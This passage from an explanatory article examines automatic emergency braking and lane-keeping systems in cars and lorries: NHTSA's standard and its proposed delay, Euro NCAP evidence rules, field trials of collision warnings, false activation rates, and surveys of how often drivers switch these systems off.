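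The car makers' argument about variation between runs is stronger. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most of them, noted in its petition that in NHTSA's low-speed tests of three vehicles, the time to collision at the start of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. If it varied as much at 80 km/h, a car that aimed to stop just short of the obstacle and braked 0.15 seconds late would hit it at about 26 km/h. To pass every run, the maker would have to set the car to brake earlier than physically necessary. NHTSA replied that manufacturers are responsible for controlling variation between vehicles under every safety standard, and that AEB is no exception.

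NHTSA regarded the link between avoiding contact and false activation as hypothetical. Honda had described a car on a left-hand bend that brakes for a vehicle parked harmlessly on the right. The agency answered that a system able to detect the shape of the road would not make this mistake. That is a fair answer to Honda's example, since Pan and colleagues' work on curved monitoring zones deals with this error. It is less convincing for a pedestrian who may or may not stop at the kerb, because a better sensor can't detect a decision the pedestrian has not yet made.

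Most of the agency's evidence concerns how well cars avoid collisions. Of six 2023 models, one that cost less than the average new car avoided contact at least once in every condition with a vehicle ahead, although it succeeded in only two of five runs in the hardest condition. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, found that the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary vehicle in every run at 70 km/h rose from 10% for 2023 models to 56% for 2024 models.

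These results show that the technology can meet the standard on a track. They don't settle the car makers' objection, because a car can improve its score either by detecting danger better or by braking on weaker evidence. To tell which has happened, the agency would need to know how often the same cars, with the same software, brake on the road when there is no danger. Li Auto's simulations suggest that a system can get better at braking for real danger while also braking less often without cause, but they don't show that the cars in these tests did.

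NHTSA also argued that it did not have to find a car on sale that already met every requirement, because a federal appeals court had ruled in 1972 that the agency may set standards that force manufacturers to develop new technology.

Safety groups supported the strict version. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, argued that tests take place in nearly ideal conditions, so a car that must avoid contact on the track will have a margin it needs on a wet road. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, thought the requirement was consistent with the need for safety. The motoring organisation AAA and the National Safety Council predicted that it could prevent millions of injuries in five years. This seems far too optimistic, as the agency's estimate is about 120,000 over the same period.

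Volkswagen offered contrary data from 56 rear-end crashes at closing speeds below 50 km/h. It found no severe injuries, which would suggest that making a crash less severe is nearly as good as avoiding it. The company acknowledged that the sample was too small to be statistically significant. By the rule of three, the true share of such crashes with severe injuries could be as high as about 5%.

A rough calculation shows how much the false-activation rate matters. Americans drive cars and light trucks about 5 trillion km a year. If the standard caused one extra instance of false braking per 100,000 km, there would be about 50 million more each year, or 2,000 for each injury the agency expects to prevent or reduce. Leaving deaths aside, the standard would do more harm than good if more than one in 2,000 of these caused a comparable injury. If it caused only one extra instance per 3.5 million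 km, that threshold would be one in 60.

Most unneeded braking harms nobody, and a rate of one injury in 60 seems very unlikely. One in 2,000 is more plausible, particularly for hard braking at motorway speed with a lorry close behind. The difference between the two rates matters a lot, but the standard's two false-activation tests can't distinguish between them.

### The proposal to wait until 2031

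NHTSA refused to relax the no-contact requirement in November 2024, and the Alliance challenged the standard in court in January 2025. That same month, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025) postponed the effective date of the November amendments. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, attributed car makers' uncertainty to the litigation, further regulatory action and a freeze imposed by the Trump administration. In April 2026 it was still unclear when and in what form the standard would apply.

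On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers, and companies that complete or alter vehicles, would have until September 2032. The proposal also clarifies how far the speed may vary during a test and adds procedures to check that the car detects a fault in its AEB and alerts the driver. Under the announced changes, a car would still have to avoid touching the obstacle.

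The agency justified the delay with preliminary tests of 2025 models, which had difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in poor light. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". Two years earlier, the agency had called the improvement in 2024 models significant progress. Both statements can be true because the earlier figures came from cars approaching a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h, while the standard goes up to 100 km/h and includes pedestrians at night.

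These reasons concern misses, and the announcement gives no evidence that cars brake needlessly. But the agency asks the public for data on false-positive braking and on the dangers of unexpected braking, so it no longer treats the question as settled. Comments are due within 60 days of the proposal's official publication.

The most useful reply would come from a manufacturer whose car does well in the no-contact tests. It would include the number of false activations by the car's current software, the distance driven, the mix of roads and the rule for deciding that an activation was false. Neither a count alone nor a rate for an older version that brakes later would help much.

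Safety groups object to the delay. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called it "an unnecessary delay that further imperils the safety of all" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The group finds the delay hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the introduction of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking. The comparison is partly fair, but a self-driving car can carry more sensors than an ordinary one, and its maker can restrict where it drives.

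Most new cars will have some form of AEB during the delay. About 90% of light vehicles built in 2022 already had it, under a voluntary commitment that covered low speeds. The delay therefore affects how well AEB has to work in fast traffic and in the dark, where the car makers say the risk of needless braking is greatest.

### Euro NCAP asks for the maker's own evidence

If a car's automatic braking can reduce its speed by more than 35 km/h, Euro NCAP's 2026 ratings require the manufacturer to submit a dossier showing that false activations are rare. Testers may also check the car in harmless scenarios, and they log unwanted activations while driving it on public roads.

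Matching the strength of the evidence to the amount of braking makes sense. At 8 m/s², a car takes about 1.2 seconds to lose 35 km/h, long enough to put a driver following closely in danger. A system that can only brake briefly does less harm when it brakes by mistake, so its maker can reasonably rely on weaker evidence.

A manufacturer's dossier can draw on replay and fleet data from millions of kilometres, far more than a test laboratory could drive. But the manufacturer decides which activations to count as wrong. If a car brakes because a pedestrian has stepped up to the kerb, one company might record a false activation and another a justified response. Their figures are comparable only if they define false activations the same way and collect data on similar roads.

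The road drives provide an independent check, but only for frequent errors. If a tester drove 3,000 km without an unwanted activation, this would rule out rates above one per 1,000 km. A car that brakes wrongly once every 10,000 km, or more than twice a year for an average American driver, would still have a 74% chance of completing the test without an error.

Road drives are much better suited to testing warnings than interventions, because warnings are far more common. With the early system in the road trial that Lees and Lee cite, a tester would hear about eight false alarms in 3,000 km. That is enough to identify an unusually irritating car, and Euro NCAP has promised to address irritating systems. But a car that hardly ever beeps could still brake for bridges, so an annoyance rating can't replace the dossier.

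### Problems found after sale

Once a model is on sale, its customers drive more in a day than its testers could in months. If a million cars each drive 25,000 km a year and brake wrongly once per 100,000 km, they will brake wrongly 250,000 times a year. If drivers report one in a thousand of these events, the regulator gets 250 complaints.

The regulator can't tell from complaints how common a fault is without knowing what share of affected drivers report it. The hundreds of reports in France could come from a common fault that few people bothered to report, or from a rare one that frightened nearly everyone who experienced it into reporting it. Complaints are more useful for showing patterns, such as many reports about one model, one stretch of road or one software version.

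Drivers can start reporting false alarms within a day of a software update. In October 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars because of a fault in a new version of its driver assistance software. It had sent the software to owners who were trying it out before general release, and by the next morning some were reporting false collision warnings and unexpected braking. Tesla traced the fault to a break in communication between two computer chips, which made the software misjudge the speed of other vehicles. The company knew of no crashes or injuries.

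If those cars averaged 50 km a day, together they covered about 585,000 km daily, nearly twice the distance needed to show a rate below one per 100,000 km. But customers found the fault while driving in traffic. Any evidence from earlier versions had also lost much of its value, because the fault arrived with an update.

Tesla sent out a corrected version within about two days of the faulty one. Until it arrived, the company stopped the false activations by switching off collision warning and automatic braking in affected cars.

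## Measuring acceptance in field trials

A manufacturer that knows how often its system activates wrongly may still not know whether drivers will tolerate it. To find out, researchers lend people equipped vehicles for weeks or months, record every activation and ask for opinions afterwards. The large American trials ran between 2003 and 2015. Their activation rates are out of date, but their findings about drivers' opinions, and how hard those opinions are to measure, are still useful.

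### Asking drivers what they think

The van der Laan scale, published in 1997, is a questionnaire for new vehicle technology. The driver rates the technology on nine pairs of opposite words, such as useful and useless, or irritating and likeable, with each answer scored from −2 to +2. The average of five answers gives a usefulness score, and the average of the other four gives a satisfaction score.

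Suppose a driver's five usefulness answers are 2, 1, 1, 2 and 1, and her four satisfaction answers are −1, −1, 0 and −1. Her average scores are 1.4 for usefulness and −0.75 for satisfaction, so she thinks the warnings help but doesn't like having them. A single overall rating would hide this difference. The scale doesn't show why her satisfaction is low, however. The warnings could be too frequent, too harsh in tone or too late.

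Other questionnaires follow the technology acceptance model, which predicts whether people will use a technology based on how useful and easy to use they think it is. The model suits a navigation system, which drivers operate. They don't operate a collision warning, so they can find it easy to use and still think it beeps too much.

Researchers also ask whether drivers would buy the system. Najm, Stearns and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluation of an Automotive Rear-End Collision Avoidance System*, asked 66 people who had driven with forward collision warning (FCW) for about three weeks. Just under half said they would probably or definitely consider buying it, and a more refined estimate of how many would buy it came to just over a quarter. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer fell from 3.1 to 2.5 when the question mentioned a price of $1,000. A driver who refuses to pay that may still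 be happy with a system that comes with the car, and where the law requires the system, drivers don't have to decide whether to buy it.

The same drivers watched video clips of their own alerts and rated each one as useful or not. This ties each opinion to a particular event, which a general questionnaire doesn't do. But the drivers already knew how each event had ended, and because the clips showed only alerts, they couldn't rate dangers the system had missed.

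### The ACAS trial

The 66 drivers came from the Automotive Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) trial in Michigan, which NHTSA's *Automotive Collision Avoidance System Field Operational Test Report* (2005) describes. In all, 96 people drove 137,000 miles in Buick saloons fitted with FCW and adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed but slows to keep a gap to the vehicle ahead. The drivers were in their 20s, 40s and 60s, with equal numbers of men and women. Most had a car for four weeks, and both systems stayed off for the first week to provide a baseline.

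The researchers changed the warning software twice during the trial. Fifteen people drove with the first version, 15 with the second and 66 with the third. Najm and colleagues at the Volpe Center, a government research centre, evaluated the trial independently. They analysed only the 66 people who used the third version because they considered the software changes too large to compare the groups.

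Drivers liked adaptive cruise control. They used it for 37% of the distance they drove while it was available, compared with 20% for ordinary cruise control in the first week. Najm and colleagues estimated that 44% would buy it. Drivers were divided over forward collision warning. It averaged 0.92 for usefulness and 0.52 for satisfaction on the van der Laan scale, but 12 of the 66 drivers gave it negative scores on both. Another seven found it useful but unsatisfying, and nobody found it satisfying but useless. The cars had no switch to turn off the crash alerts, but about 41% of drivers said they would have used one.

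Drivers switch on cruise control when it suits them, so use is a good measure of how well they accept it. Forward collision warning (FCW) interrupts drivers, and in this trial they had no way to stop using it, so use could not measure their acceptance of it.

The most urgent alert combined a beep with a flashing symbol, and drivers received about 1.1 of these per 100 miles. When drivers were not using cruise control, these alerts had the following causes.

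| Cause of the alert | Share |
|---|---|
| Stationary object that was never in the car's path, such as a sign or mailbox | 36% |
| Moving vehicle that was in the same lane for only part of the approach, for example one turning off | 32% |
| Moving vehicle in the same lane throughout | 27% |
| Moving vehicle that was never in the car's path | 3% |
| Vehicle crossing the car's path | 2% |
| Other, including a stopped vehicle in the lane | Under 1% |

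Stationary objects caused false activations, and most alerts for vehicles that were turning off or being overtaken were unnecessary. Drivers braked after 88% of alerts for a vehicle that stayed in their lane, but after 30% of alerts for conflicts that a turn or lane change would normally resolve.

How many alerts count as worthwhile depends on who judges them. Drivers rated 34% of the alerts in their video clips as useful. Najm and colleagues judged that only about 3% of all alerts warned of a potential rear-end collision. A designer who counted only that 3% as correct would reject many alerts that drivers found useful.

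### Why complaints about false alarms did not match the alert rate

According to NHTSA's report, false alarms made drivers' acceptance of forward collision warning (FCW) mixed, yet acceptance was not significantly related to how many alerts a driver received. These findings seem to conflict, because if false alarms put drivers off, those who received more alerts should have liked the system less.

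Both findings can be true because the first comes from drivers' comments about their own alerts, while the second compares different drivers. For example, a 65-year-old man might hear 20 alerts and find most of them reassuring, while a 25-year-old woman hears five, four of them for mailboxes on her own road. Both would be happier with fewer false alarms, but he would like the system more than she does despite hearing more alerts.

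In the trial, drivers' age accounted for about 35% of the variation in how annoying they found unnecessary alerts. The number of alerts never accounted for more than about 8% of the variation in answers to any question.

The data were also limited. Each driver heard roughly 11 urgent alerts, and with only 66 drivers, a relationship has to account for about 6% of the variation to be statistically significant. A real but modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

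The researchers did find five significant relationships between alerts and drivers' answers. Drivers who heard more alerts that were not false, including unnecessary ones, were more likely to say they would have switched the system off. This would fit the idea that needless alerts wear people down even when the cause is visible. But the researchers compared seven measures of alerts with 15 questions, and if they tested every combination, they would expect about five significant results by chance.

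In the ACAS trial, drivers largely determined their own alert rates by how and where they drove, so the trial doesn't show that the alert rate is unimportant. To test whether it matters, researchers would have to randomly assign similar drivers to different alert thresholds.

### Older drivers

Older drivers were more favourable on nearly every measure. In the ACAS trial, drivers in their 60s gave FCW an average satisfaction score of 1.24, compared with 0.29 for those in their 40s and 0.05 for those in their 20s. The oldest group also rated 43% of their video clips as useful, compared with 25% for the youngest. The age difference in usefulness scores was smaller and not statistically significant.

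In the discussion groups, several older drivers said the warnings made up for failing eyesight, for instance at dusk. *Use, perceptions, and benefits of automotive technologies among aging drivers* (Eby, Molnar and colleagues, 2016) cites test-track research in which older drivers did not change their following distance as false alarms increased, which suggests that they tolerated false alarms better. It also cites simulator research in which older drivers were more forgiving of a false alarm when they understood its cause.

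Older drivers may have received fewer warnings or interventions, since they tend to leave longer gaps and may drive on different roads, so their higher acceptance doesn't necessarily mean they are more tolerant. A manufacturer that tests a system mainly on people in their 60s will probably overestimate how well younger buyers will receive it.

### Liking a system and driving more safely

The next large American trials, in the Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems (IVBSS) programme, fitted cars and lorries with FCW, lane drift warnings and lane change warnings. The cars also had a warning for taking bends too fast. When several threats arose at once, the system warned only of the most dangerous.

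In the car trial, 108 people each had a car for 40 days, with the warnings on for roughly the last four weeks. Eby and colleagues report that drivers rated the bend warnings among the least useful parts of the system and didn't take bends any differently when the warnings were on.

Eight of the 108 drivers said the system had prevented a crash, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *In Michigan, 8 of 108 volunteers who drove light vehicles* (2013). This is far more than the trial could plausibly have prevented. The drivers had the warnings for a combined total of about nine years of driving, which would produce about 0.3 crashes of any kind at the 2004 American crash rates that Källhammer and colleagues used. Even allowing for minor bumps that nobody reports, most of the eight drivers would probably have avoided the crash anyway. Their answers show that they valued the warnings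 but don't measure how many crashes the warnings prevented.

Stevens (2012), in *The Relationship between Driver Acceptance and System Effectiveness*, compared acceptance with effectiveness using data from the IVBSS car trial. He measured effectiveness by how much each driver's near-crashes fell, and acceptance by a questionnaire. Acceptance was positive overall but slightly lower among drivers whose near-crashes fell more. This pattern was strongest among drivers aged 60 to 70. Older drivers also rated the system higher and were more likely to want more alerts, and a smaller share of the alerts they received were false.

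The paper's title asks whether older drivers relied on the system too much. A driver who relies on the warnings may like them very much and still have as many near-crashes as before. Another possible explanation is that a driver who finds the beeping unpleasant leaves a longer gap to avoid it, and so has fewer near-crashes. Some ACAS drivers said they had driven more cautiously for this reason.

Acceptance is a poor substitute for measuring safety. In the ACAS trial, drivers spent 25.5% of their following time within one second of the vehicle ahead when forward collision warning and adaptive cruise control were on, down from 30%. But the warnings did not change how often drivers closed in rapidly on another vehicle, how severe those approaches became or when they braked. Najm and colleagues projected that the two systems together could prevent about 10% of rear-end crashes, with a plausible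 range of 3% to 17%, but they couldn't separate the systems' effects.

The IVBSS lorry trial gave each driver much more experience. Transport Topics' *Integrated Safety Systems Get High Marks From Drivers Who Participated in Testing* reports that 18 drivers from one freight company covered more than 600,000 miles in ten months. That averages over 33,000 miles each, compared with about 1,200 miles with the systems on for an average ACAS driver. Some said the technology had helped them avoid accidents, but they called the frequent false alarms "annoyances", so long experience evidently didn't stop the alarms from bothering them.

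### False, advisory and imminent activations in lorries

Virginia Tech and NHTSA later followed 150 lorries from seven companies between 2013 and 2015. Svenson, Grove and colleagues, in *Using Naturalistic Data to Evaluate Heavy Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems Performance*, recorded 885,241 activations over at least 2.4 million miles and reviewed about 6,000 of them on video. They classed an activation as false if an object outside the lorry's path had triggered it, imminent if the driver had to respond at once to avoid a crash or a similar event, and advisory if there was a possible threat but no immediate need to act.

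The lorries had systems from two manufacturers. Each cell gives the figure for company A, then for company B.

| Activation | Imminent | Advisory | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking | 31% / 60% | 68% / 13% | 0.4% / 27% |
| Warning of an impact | 9% / 15% | 87% / 70% | 4% / 15% |
| Warning of a short following distance | 0.6% / 0.1% | 97% / 99% | 3% / 0.7% |
| Warning of a stationary object | 0% / 0% | 2% / 3% | 98% / 97% |
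| Lane departure warning | 22% / 34% | 76% / 65% | 2% / 1% |

For lane departure warnings, the imminent column counts unintentional departures that the driver had to correct.

Almost every warning of a stationary object was false, often because of a bridge, an overhead sign or a guardrail on a bend. Drivers may not distinguish these warnings from the equally urgent ones for moving vehicles, so the false alarms could damage trust in both.

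Weighting each kind of radar-based activation by how often it occurred gives a false activation rate of about 6% for company A and 2% for company B. On that basis, A's drivers received a false activation about every two hours and B's about every ten hours. Among the activations that the researchers reviewed, 11% were false for A and 18% for B. These unweighted rates misleadingly make B look worse because the researchers reviewed every automatic braking and nearly every impact warning, but only a tiny fraction of the far more common distance warnings.

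B still had the more serious problem, because eight of its 30 automatic brakings were false, compared with one of A's 234. A driver would probably forgive several false beeps more easily than one false braking at motorway speed, so a single rate that combines the two can't show which system drivers would prefer.

The trial recorded no rear-end crashes of the kind these systems are meant to prevent. It covered more than 3 million miles, according to Transport Topics' *Collision Avoidance Systems Succeed in NHTSA Field Test*. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one per million miles, and the trial had no comparison group without the systems.

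### What better sensors change

The forward radar in ACAS could not reliably tell a stopped car from a mailbox. Only one of the trial's 240 alerts for stationary objects was for a vehicle that was in the way. Both evaluations recommended ignoring objects that the system had never detected moving. The automatic braking on the lorries already ignored such objects, which avoided many false activations but left it unable to brake for a broken-down car.

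Najm and colleagues suggested adding a camera to identify what the radar had detected. The IVBSS vehicles had both sensors, along with satellite positioning and digital maps, according to *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety System (IVBSS)*. The lorries' systems would not have braked for a stationary car, but the insurers' tests described earlier showed that many recent cars can do so.

The 36% of ACAS alerts caused by roadside objects is therefore not a reliable guide to new cars. The 32% that involved vehicles turning off or being overtaken are harder to eliminate, because even with better sensors the system has to predict what drivers will do. As sensors improve, unnecessary activations should make up a growing share of the remaining wrong activations.

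Drivers now hear more kinds of warning, including those about speed and distraction. Their patience with forward collision warnings (FCW) may depend on how often the other warnings sound, and a trial of FCW alone can't measure that effect.

### How long a trial must run

Drivers behave unusually when a system is new. In the first week with FCW, ACAS drivers had about seven more close approaches to other vehicles per 100 miles than in the following weeks, apparently because they were testing it. Some tried to set off the beep by tailgating, but that triggered only the visual alert. Drivers also changed the sensitivity of the early visual warnings more than twice as often as they did later. Opinions from the first week therefore shouldn't count for much.

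Najm and colleagues recommended three weeks per driver for future trials: one without the system, one to get used to it and one to measure. That would allow about 120 drivers for roughly the cost of the ACAS trial. Three weeks may be long enough to measure following distances, but too short to find out whether drivers value the system.

The Volpe Center counted about one alert to a potential rear-end collision every 3,500 miles. An ACAS driver covered about 1,200 miles with the systems on, so if these alerts were spread evenly, about seven in ten drivers would never have received one. Those drivers would have judged the system only by alerts they didn't need, whereas drivers who did receive alerts to real threats thought better of it.

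The trial would need about 10,400 miles per driver, or six months at the same pace, to give each driver a 95% chance of at least one such alert. Najm and colleagues also considered six to eight weeks with about 40 drivers, about 60% of whom would receive an alert of this kind within eight weeks. The European euroFOT trial, which began in 2008 and involved over 900 cars and lorries, came closer to what is needed. It ran for three months without the systems and nine months with them, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation.

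### Drivers whom the average hides

The average ACAS driver received 1.1 urgent alerts per 100 miles, but individual rates ranged from 0.08 to 4.34. Over 1,200 miles, the driver with the lowest rate would hear one alert and the driver with the highest would hear 52. An alert threshold that seems reasonable for the average driver may be intolerable for the driver with the highest rate.

Part of the difference comes from road type, since alerts were six times as frequent on ordinary roads as on motorways. Driving style also explains some of it, as drivers with at least one accident on record received about 50% more alerts per kilometre than those with none. A collision warning might help these drivers most, but they are also the most exposed to its errors. If they switch it off, much of the safety benefit may be lost with little change in average acceptance.

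A trial should therefore report how alerts and ratings are distributed, and give separate results for the drivers who received the most alerts. With 66 drivers, the top tenth is only six or seven people, which is another reason to recruit more drivers.

### Who volunteers

The ACAS researchers expected every 100 postcards they sent to produce ten phone calls and one suitable driver. People who call about a trial of new car technology are probably more curious about it than most. The researchers also selected people who drove a lot, screened them for health and driving record, and paid them $250, plus $50 for a second questionnaire. The volunteers drove an average of 93 minutes a day, compared with 82 in a national survey.

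The drivers also knew that cameras were recording them. One admitted that being in a trial had made them try to drive more safely. This could explain some of the increase in following distance, although the cameras were there in the baseline week too.

The systems in these trials are also a selected group. The IVBSS car trial could begin only after a pilot had shown positive driver acceptance, according to the *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems (IVBSS) light vehicle extended pilot test summary report*. It is sensible to screen out systems that drivers dislike before spending a year on testing, but a favourable result in the main trial is then partly due to that screening.

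Together, these effects probably make acceptance look higher than it would be among ordinary buyers. Complaints from volunteers are more informative, since they come from people who were inclined to like the system.

### Results that would show a system acts too often

The most convincing evidence would come from randomly assigning drivers to a normal or a stricter threshold. The normal threshold would be too lenient if drivers with the stricter one were more satisfied and responded to real dangers at least as well, and the system missed few additional dangers. Giving each driver both thresholds in random order, with the switch halfway through, would also remove the differences between people that obscured the ACAS results.

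Without such an experiment, researchers can look for a kind of activation that drivers almost never find useful. The ACAS alerts for stationary objects are the clearest example. Removing them would have eliminated more than a third of the urgent alerts, but also one justified alert out of 240. Another sign would be a fall in the same driver's ratings or responses over several months, particularly if it followed a run of unneeded alerts.

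Drivers can like a system even when they don't find many of its alerts useful. The ACAS drivers who were consistently positive about FCW rated only half of their video clips as useful, while those who were consistently negative rated 11% as useful. The share of useful alerts that drivers need in order to accept a system may lie between these figures. But people who dislike a system may also judge each of its alerts more harshly, so the trial can't separate the effect of the alerts on drivers' opinions from the effect of those opinions on the ratings.

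## Default settings and the off switch

A driver who dislikes a system can usually switch it off, and from then on it misses every danger. The loss is easy to calculate:

real benefit = crashes prevented when on × share of driving with it on.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a lane keeping system prevents 20% of the crashes it could affect when it is on, but drivers have it on for only half of their driving. It then prevents 10% of those crashes overall. A gentler version might prevent only 15% when on but stay on for 80% of driving, which gives 12%. The gentler version would prevent more crashes, even though the first would do better on a test track.

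### What the systems prevent, and how often they are on

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared American police reports for similar cars with and without each system. In its 2017 analysis, cars with both forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead about 50% less often. In a 2018 analysis, lane departure warning reduced single-vehicle, sideswipe and head-on crashes by 11%.

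Emergency braking has improved a little since then. In January 2025, PARTS, a partnership of car makers and the US government, reported that emergency braking reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46% in models from 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in models from 2021 to 2023. It reduced crashes with pedestrians by only 9%. Drivers don't have to know that their car has AEB, or respond to it, to benefit from it.

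In a study published in 2018, IIHS researchers also checked whether the systems were on in nearly 1,000 cars brought to dealerships for service. Front crash prevention was on in 93% of the cars that had it, and lane systems were on in 51%. The rates also differed by maker. In an earlier check of Hondas alone, lane departure warning was on in only about a third of the cars, while forward collision warning was on in all but one of 184.

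The crash figures include cars whose owners had switched the system off, so they measure its benefit in actual use. Dividing that benefit by the share of cars with the system on gives a rough estimate of what the benefit would be if nobody switched it off.

| System | Measured reduction in relevant crashes | Share of cars with it on | Estimated reduction if always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCW with AEB | 50% | 93% | 54% |
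| Lane departure warning | 11% | 51% | 22% |

On these figures, emergency braking loses about 4 percentage points of benefit because some owners switch it off, and lane departure warning loses half of its potential benefit for the same reason. If owners left lane departure warning on as often as front crash prevention, it would prevent about 20% of the relevant crashes.

The estimate for lane systems is probably too high. The crash analysis covered different cars from the ones at the dealerships, some of which had lane systems that steer as well as warn. Drivers who leave a warning on may also be more willing to respond to it, and a driver who can't stand the beeping might ignore it if she had to leave it on. For warnings, though not for AEB, the formula should include a third factor, compliance.

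The formula also assumes that driving with the system off is no more dangerous than driving with it on. If drivers switch lane keeping off for 20% of the distance they drive, but 40% of dangerous lane departures happen in that 20%, they lose 40% of the benefit. This could easily happen on country roads. MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025), a study for the international motoring federation FIA, concludes that lane keeping performs especially poorly on country roads and in bad weather, where it could do the most good.

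### What owners said in 2009

In early 2009, interviewers funded by the IIHS telephoned 380 Volvo owners and 485 Infiniti owners whose cars had some of the first crash avoidance systems on sale. Most owners said they kept the systems on most of the time, particularly forward collision warning with automatic braking and blind spot monitoring. Most also said they felt safer and wanted the systems in their next car.

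The exception was Infiniti's lane departure prevention, which drivers had to turn on each time they started the car. Owners used it less, and many didn't know they had it. Some drivers who might not object to a system therefore don't use it when it starts switched off.

False or unnecessary warnings were fairly common, and most common with the blind-spot system. Yet owners kept that system on and found lane departure warning especially annoying. The number of wrong warnings may not be the only thing that decides what people switch off, and a blind-spot light is also easy to ignore.

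Annoyance had some good effects. Many owners said that lane departure warning had made them use their indicators more, and that forward collision warning had made them leave longer gaps. But these owners had bought expensive cars with new technology, often chosen as an option. Drivers who now get the same systems because the law requires them may be less forgiving.

### What drivers say now

The survey for the FIA drew almost 13,500 responses from across Europe, with Germany, Austria, Denmark and Switzerland particularly influencing the results. Of those who answered about lane keeping, 30.7% said they actively switch it off. Only 12.8% said they switch off adaptive cruise control, and 69% used it frequently or always. Average trust was 2.80 for lane keeping and 3.76 for adaptive cruise control.

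Part of this difference comes from who has the systems. Adaptive cruise control is optional in new EU cars, as MdynamiX says, although *Driver assistance systems*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), lists it as mandatory. Its users therefore tend to be more willing than those of lane keeping, which switches on automatically.

The widely repeated figure that one in five drivers switches safety systems off comes from a summer 2026 survey of 1,350 British motorists. Censuswide, a polling company, conducted it for the car dealer group Dick Lovett. According to Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech*, 21.3% disable automatic emergency braking and nearly 18% avoid lane keeping. Many complained that the systems were too aggressive.

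If 21.3% of driving were really without AEB, it would reduce crashes by about 42% rather than 54%. But the 21.3% figure is hard to reconcile with other evidence that drivers leave AEB on far more often than lane keeping. The survey covered features ranging from heated windscreens to massaging seats, and some people may have answered that they don't "use" AEB because it has never braked for them, while others may have confused it with a different system. Newer cars may also brake needlessly more often, but a survey can't establish that.

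The claim that half of truck drivers switch their systems off, which has recently drawn attention, comes from Allianz's *Safety of vulnerable road users in urban areas* (2024), an online survey from that August. The insurer's research centre commissioned the survey, in which 2,570 drivers of heavy vehicles in five countries answered the question "Do you deactivate assistance systems?" The sample included van drivers, part-time drivers and parcel couriers. In Germany, 16% answered "often" and 34% "sometimes". Allianz UK's *Half of UK truck drivers switch off safety assistance systems* gives the total for these two answers as 54% for the United Kingdom and France, 48% for Spain and 47% for Italy.

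This doesn't mean that the systems are off for half of all driving. If German drivers who answered "often" had them off for 80% of their driving, and those who answered "sometimes" for 20%, the total would be about 20%. Other plausible readings of the two words give totals from 10% to 33%. The question also didn't separate the systems, and the list that drivers rated included reversing cameras. One German driver gave blind-spot assistance as an example of a system that wasn't always needed.

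A more recent German survey did separate them. The UADS Institute questioned more than 500 truck drivers for the German Road Safety Council (DVR). The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group that the DVR belongs to, summarised the results in *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026). The survey found that 56% of drivers switch off lane keeping, 16% speed assistance, 15% adaptive cruise control and 5% emergency braking, while 59% switch off something at least occasionally. If the 56% and 59% both refer to all the drivers, about 95% of those who switch anything off switch off lane keeping.

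| Group | Lane system off | Emergency braking off |
|---|---|---|
| Cars at American dealerships (observed) | 49% | 7% |
| German truck drivers (survey) | 56% | 5% |
| European car drivers (survey) | 31% | – |
| British car drivers (survey) | 18% | 21% |

The dealership figure covers all front crash prevention systems, including those that only warn. The survey percentages count people who switch a system off at least some of the time, so they don't measure the share of driving done with the system off.

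Auto Bild's *Assistenzsysteme im Auto*, an article in a German car magazine, reports that only 35% of drivers are "very satisfied" with their assistance systems. It attributes this to false alarms and describes one system as particularly annoying. But drivers who are merely satisfied may never turn their systems off, and a single figure for all systems hides differences as large as the one between lane keeping and adaptive cruise control.

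### Asking drivers and checking cars

Surveys depend on drivers knowing what their vehicles do. Many of the Infiniti owners didn't, and Trans.info's *More than half of truck drivers disable driver assistance systems* reports that 12% of the German truck drivers didn't know exactly which systems they had. Some drivers may also hesitate to admit that they switch off a safety system, particularly at work.

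Checking cars at a dealership avoids these problems but shows only whether a system is on at that moment. It misses drivers who switch lane keeping off for a narrow road and on again afterwards. If a system switches back on each time the car starts, the person checking will find it on even if the owner usually turns it off. This may have raised the figure for front crash prevention in the IIHS study, and it would make the method nearly useless for many new European cars, whose systems must by law reset this way.

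Records from the car itself are better because they show how much driving took place with the system off. General Motors and University of Michigan researchers collected such records from nearly 2,000 cars for a report published in 2016. Lane departure warning was off for about half of the driving, close to the dealership figure. Comparable records from current European cars would show whether drivers leave a system on when it turns back on at every start, or switch it off again.

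### Why people switch lane systems off

False activations must be one reason drivers switch these systems off. Of the German truck drivers, 53% said that warnings, interventions or false alarms bothered or distracted them, but that figure doesn't separate the three complaints. It could include drivers who find a correct warning too loud as well as drivers whose trucks brake for a bridge.

In the General Motors study, drivers were more likely to leave lane departure warning on if it vibrated the seat than if it beeped. The vibration is wrong as often as the beep, but passengers don't notice it, so it doesn't embarrass the driver in front of them. Designers can therefore make drivers less likely to switch the warning off without changing its threshold.

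Drivers also dislike being corrected when they know what they are doing. A driver who crosses a lane marking to give a cyclist room, and forgets to indicate, gets a warning or a tug on the wheel. The system has measured her position correctly, so better sensors alone won't help. MdynamiX found that drivers were dissatisfied with lane keeping's precision, its interventions, and how little it made them feel safe or less stressed. The imprecision is an engineering fault, but the other complaints could persist even if the system always located the line exactly.

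Drivers like adaptive cruise control, which accelerates and brakes for much longer than lane keeping steers, so general hostility to automation is a poor explanation for why they switch lane keeping off. Distrust doesn't usually lead people to switch everything off either. Almost 37% of the German truck drivers had little or no trust in the systems, but only 5% switched off emergency braking. Emergency braking rarely acts, so it may never have annoyed most of them.

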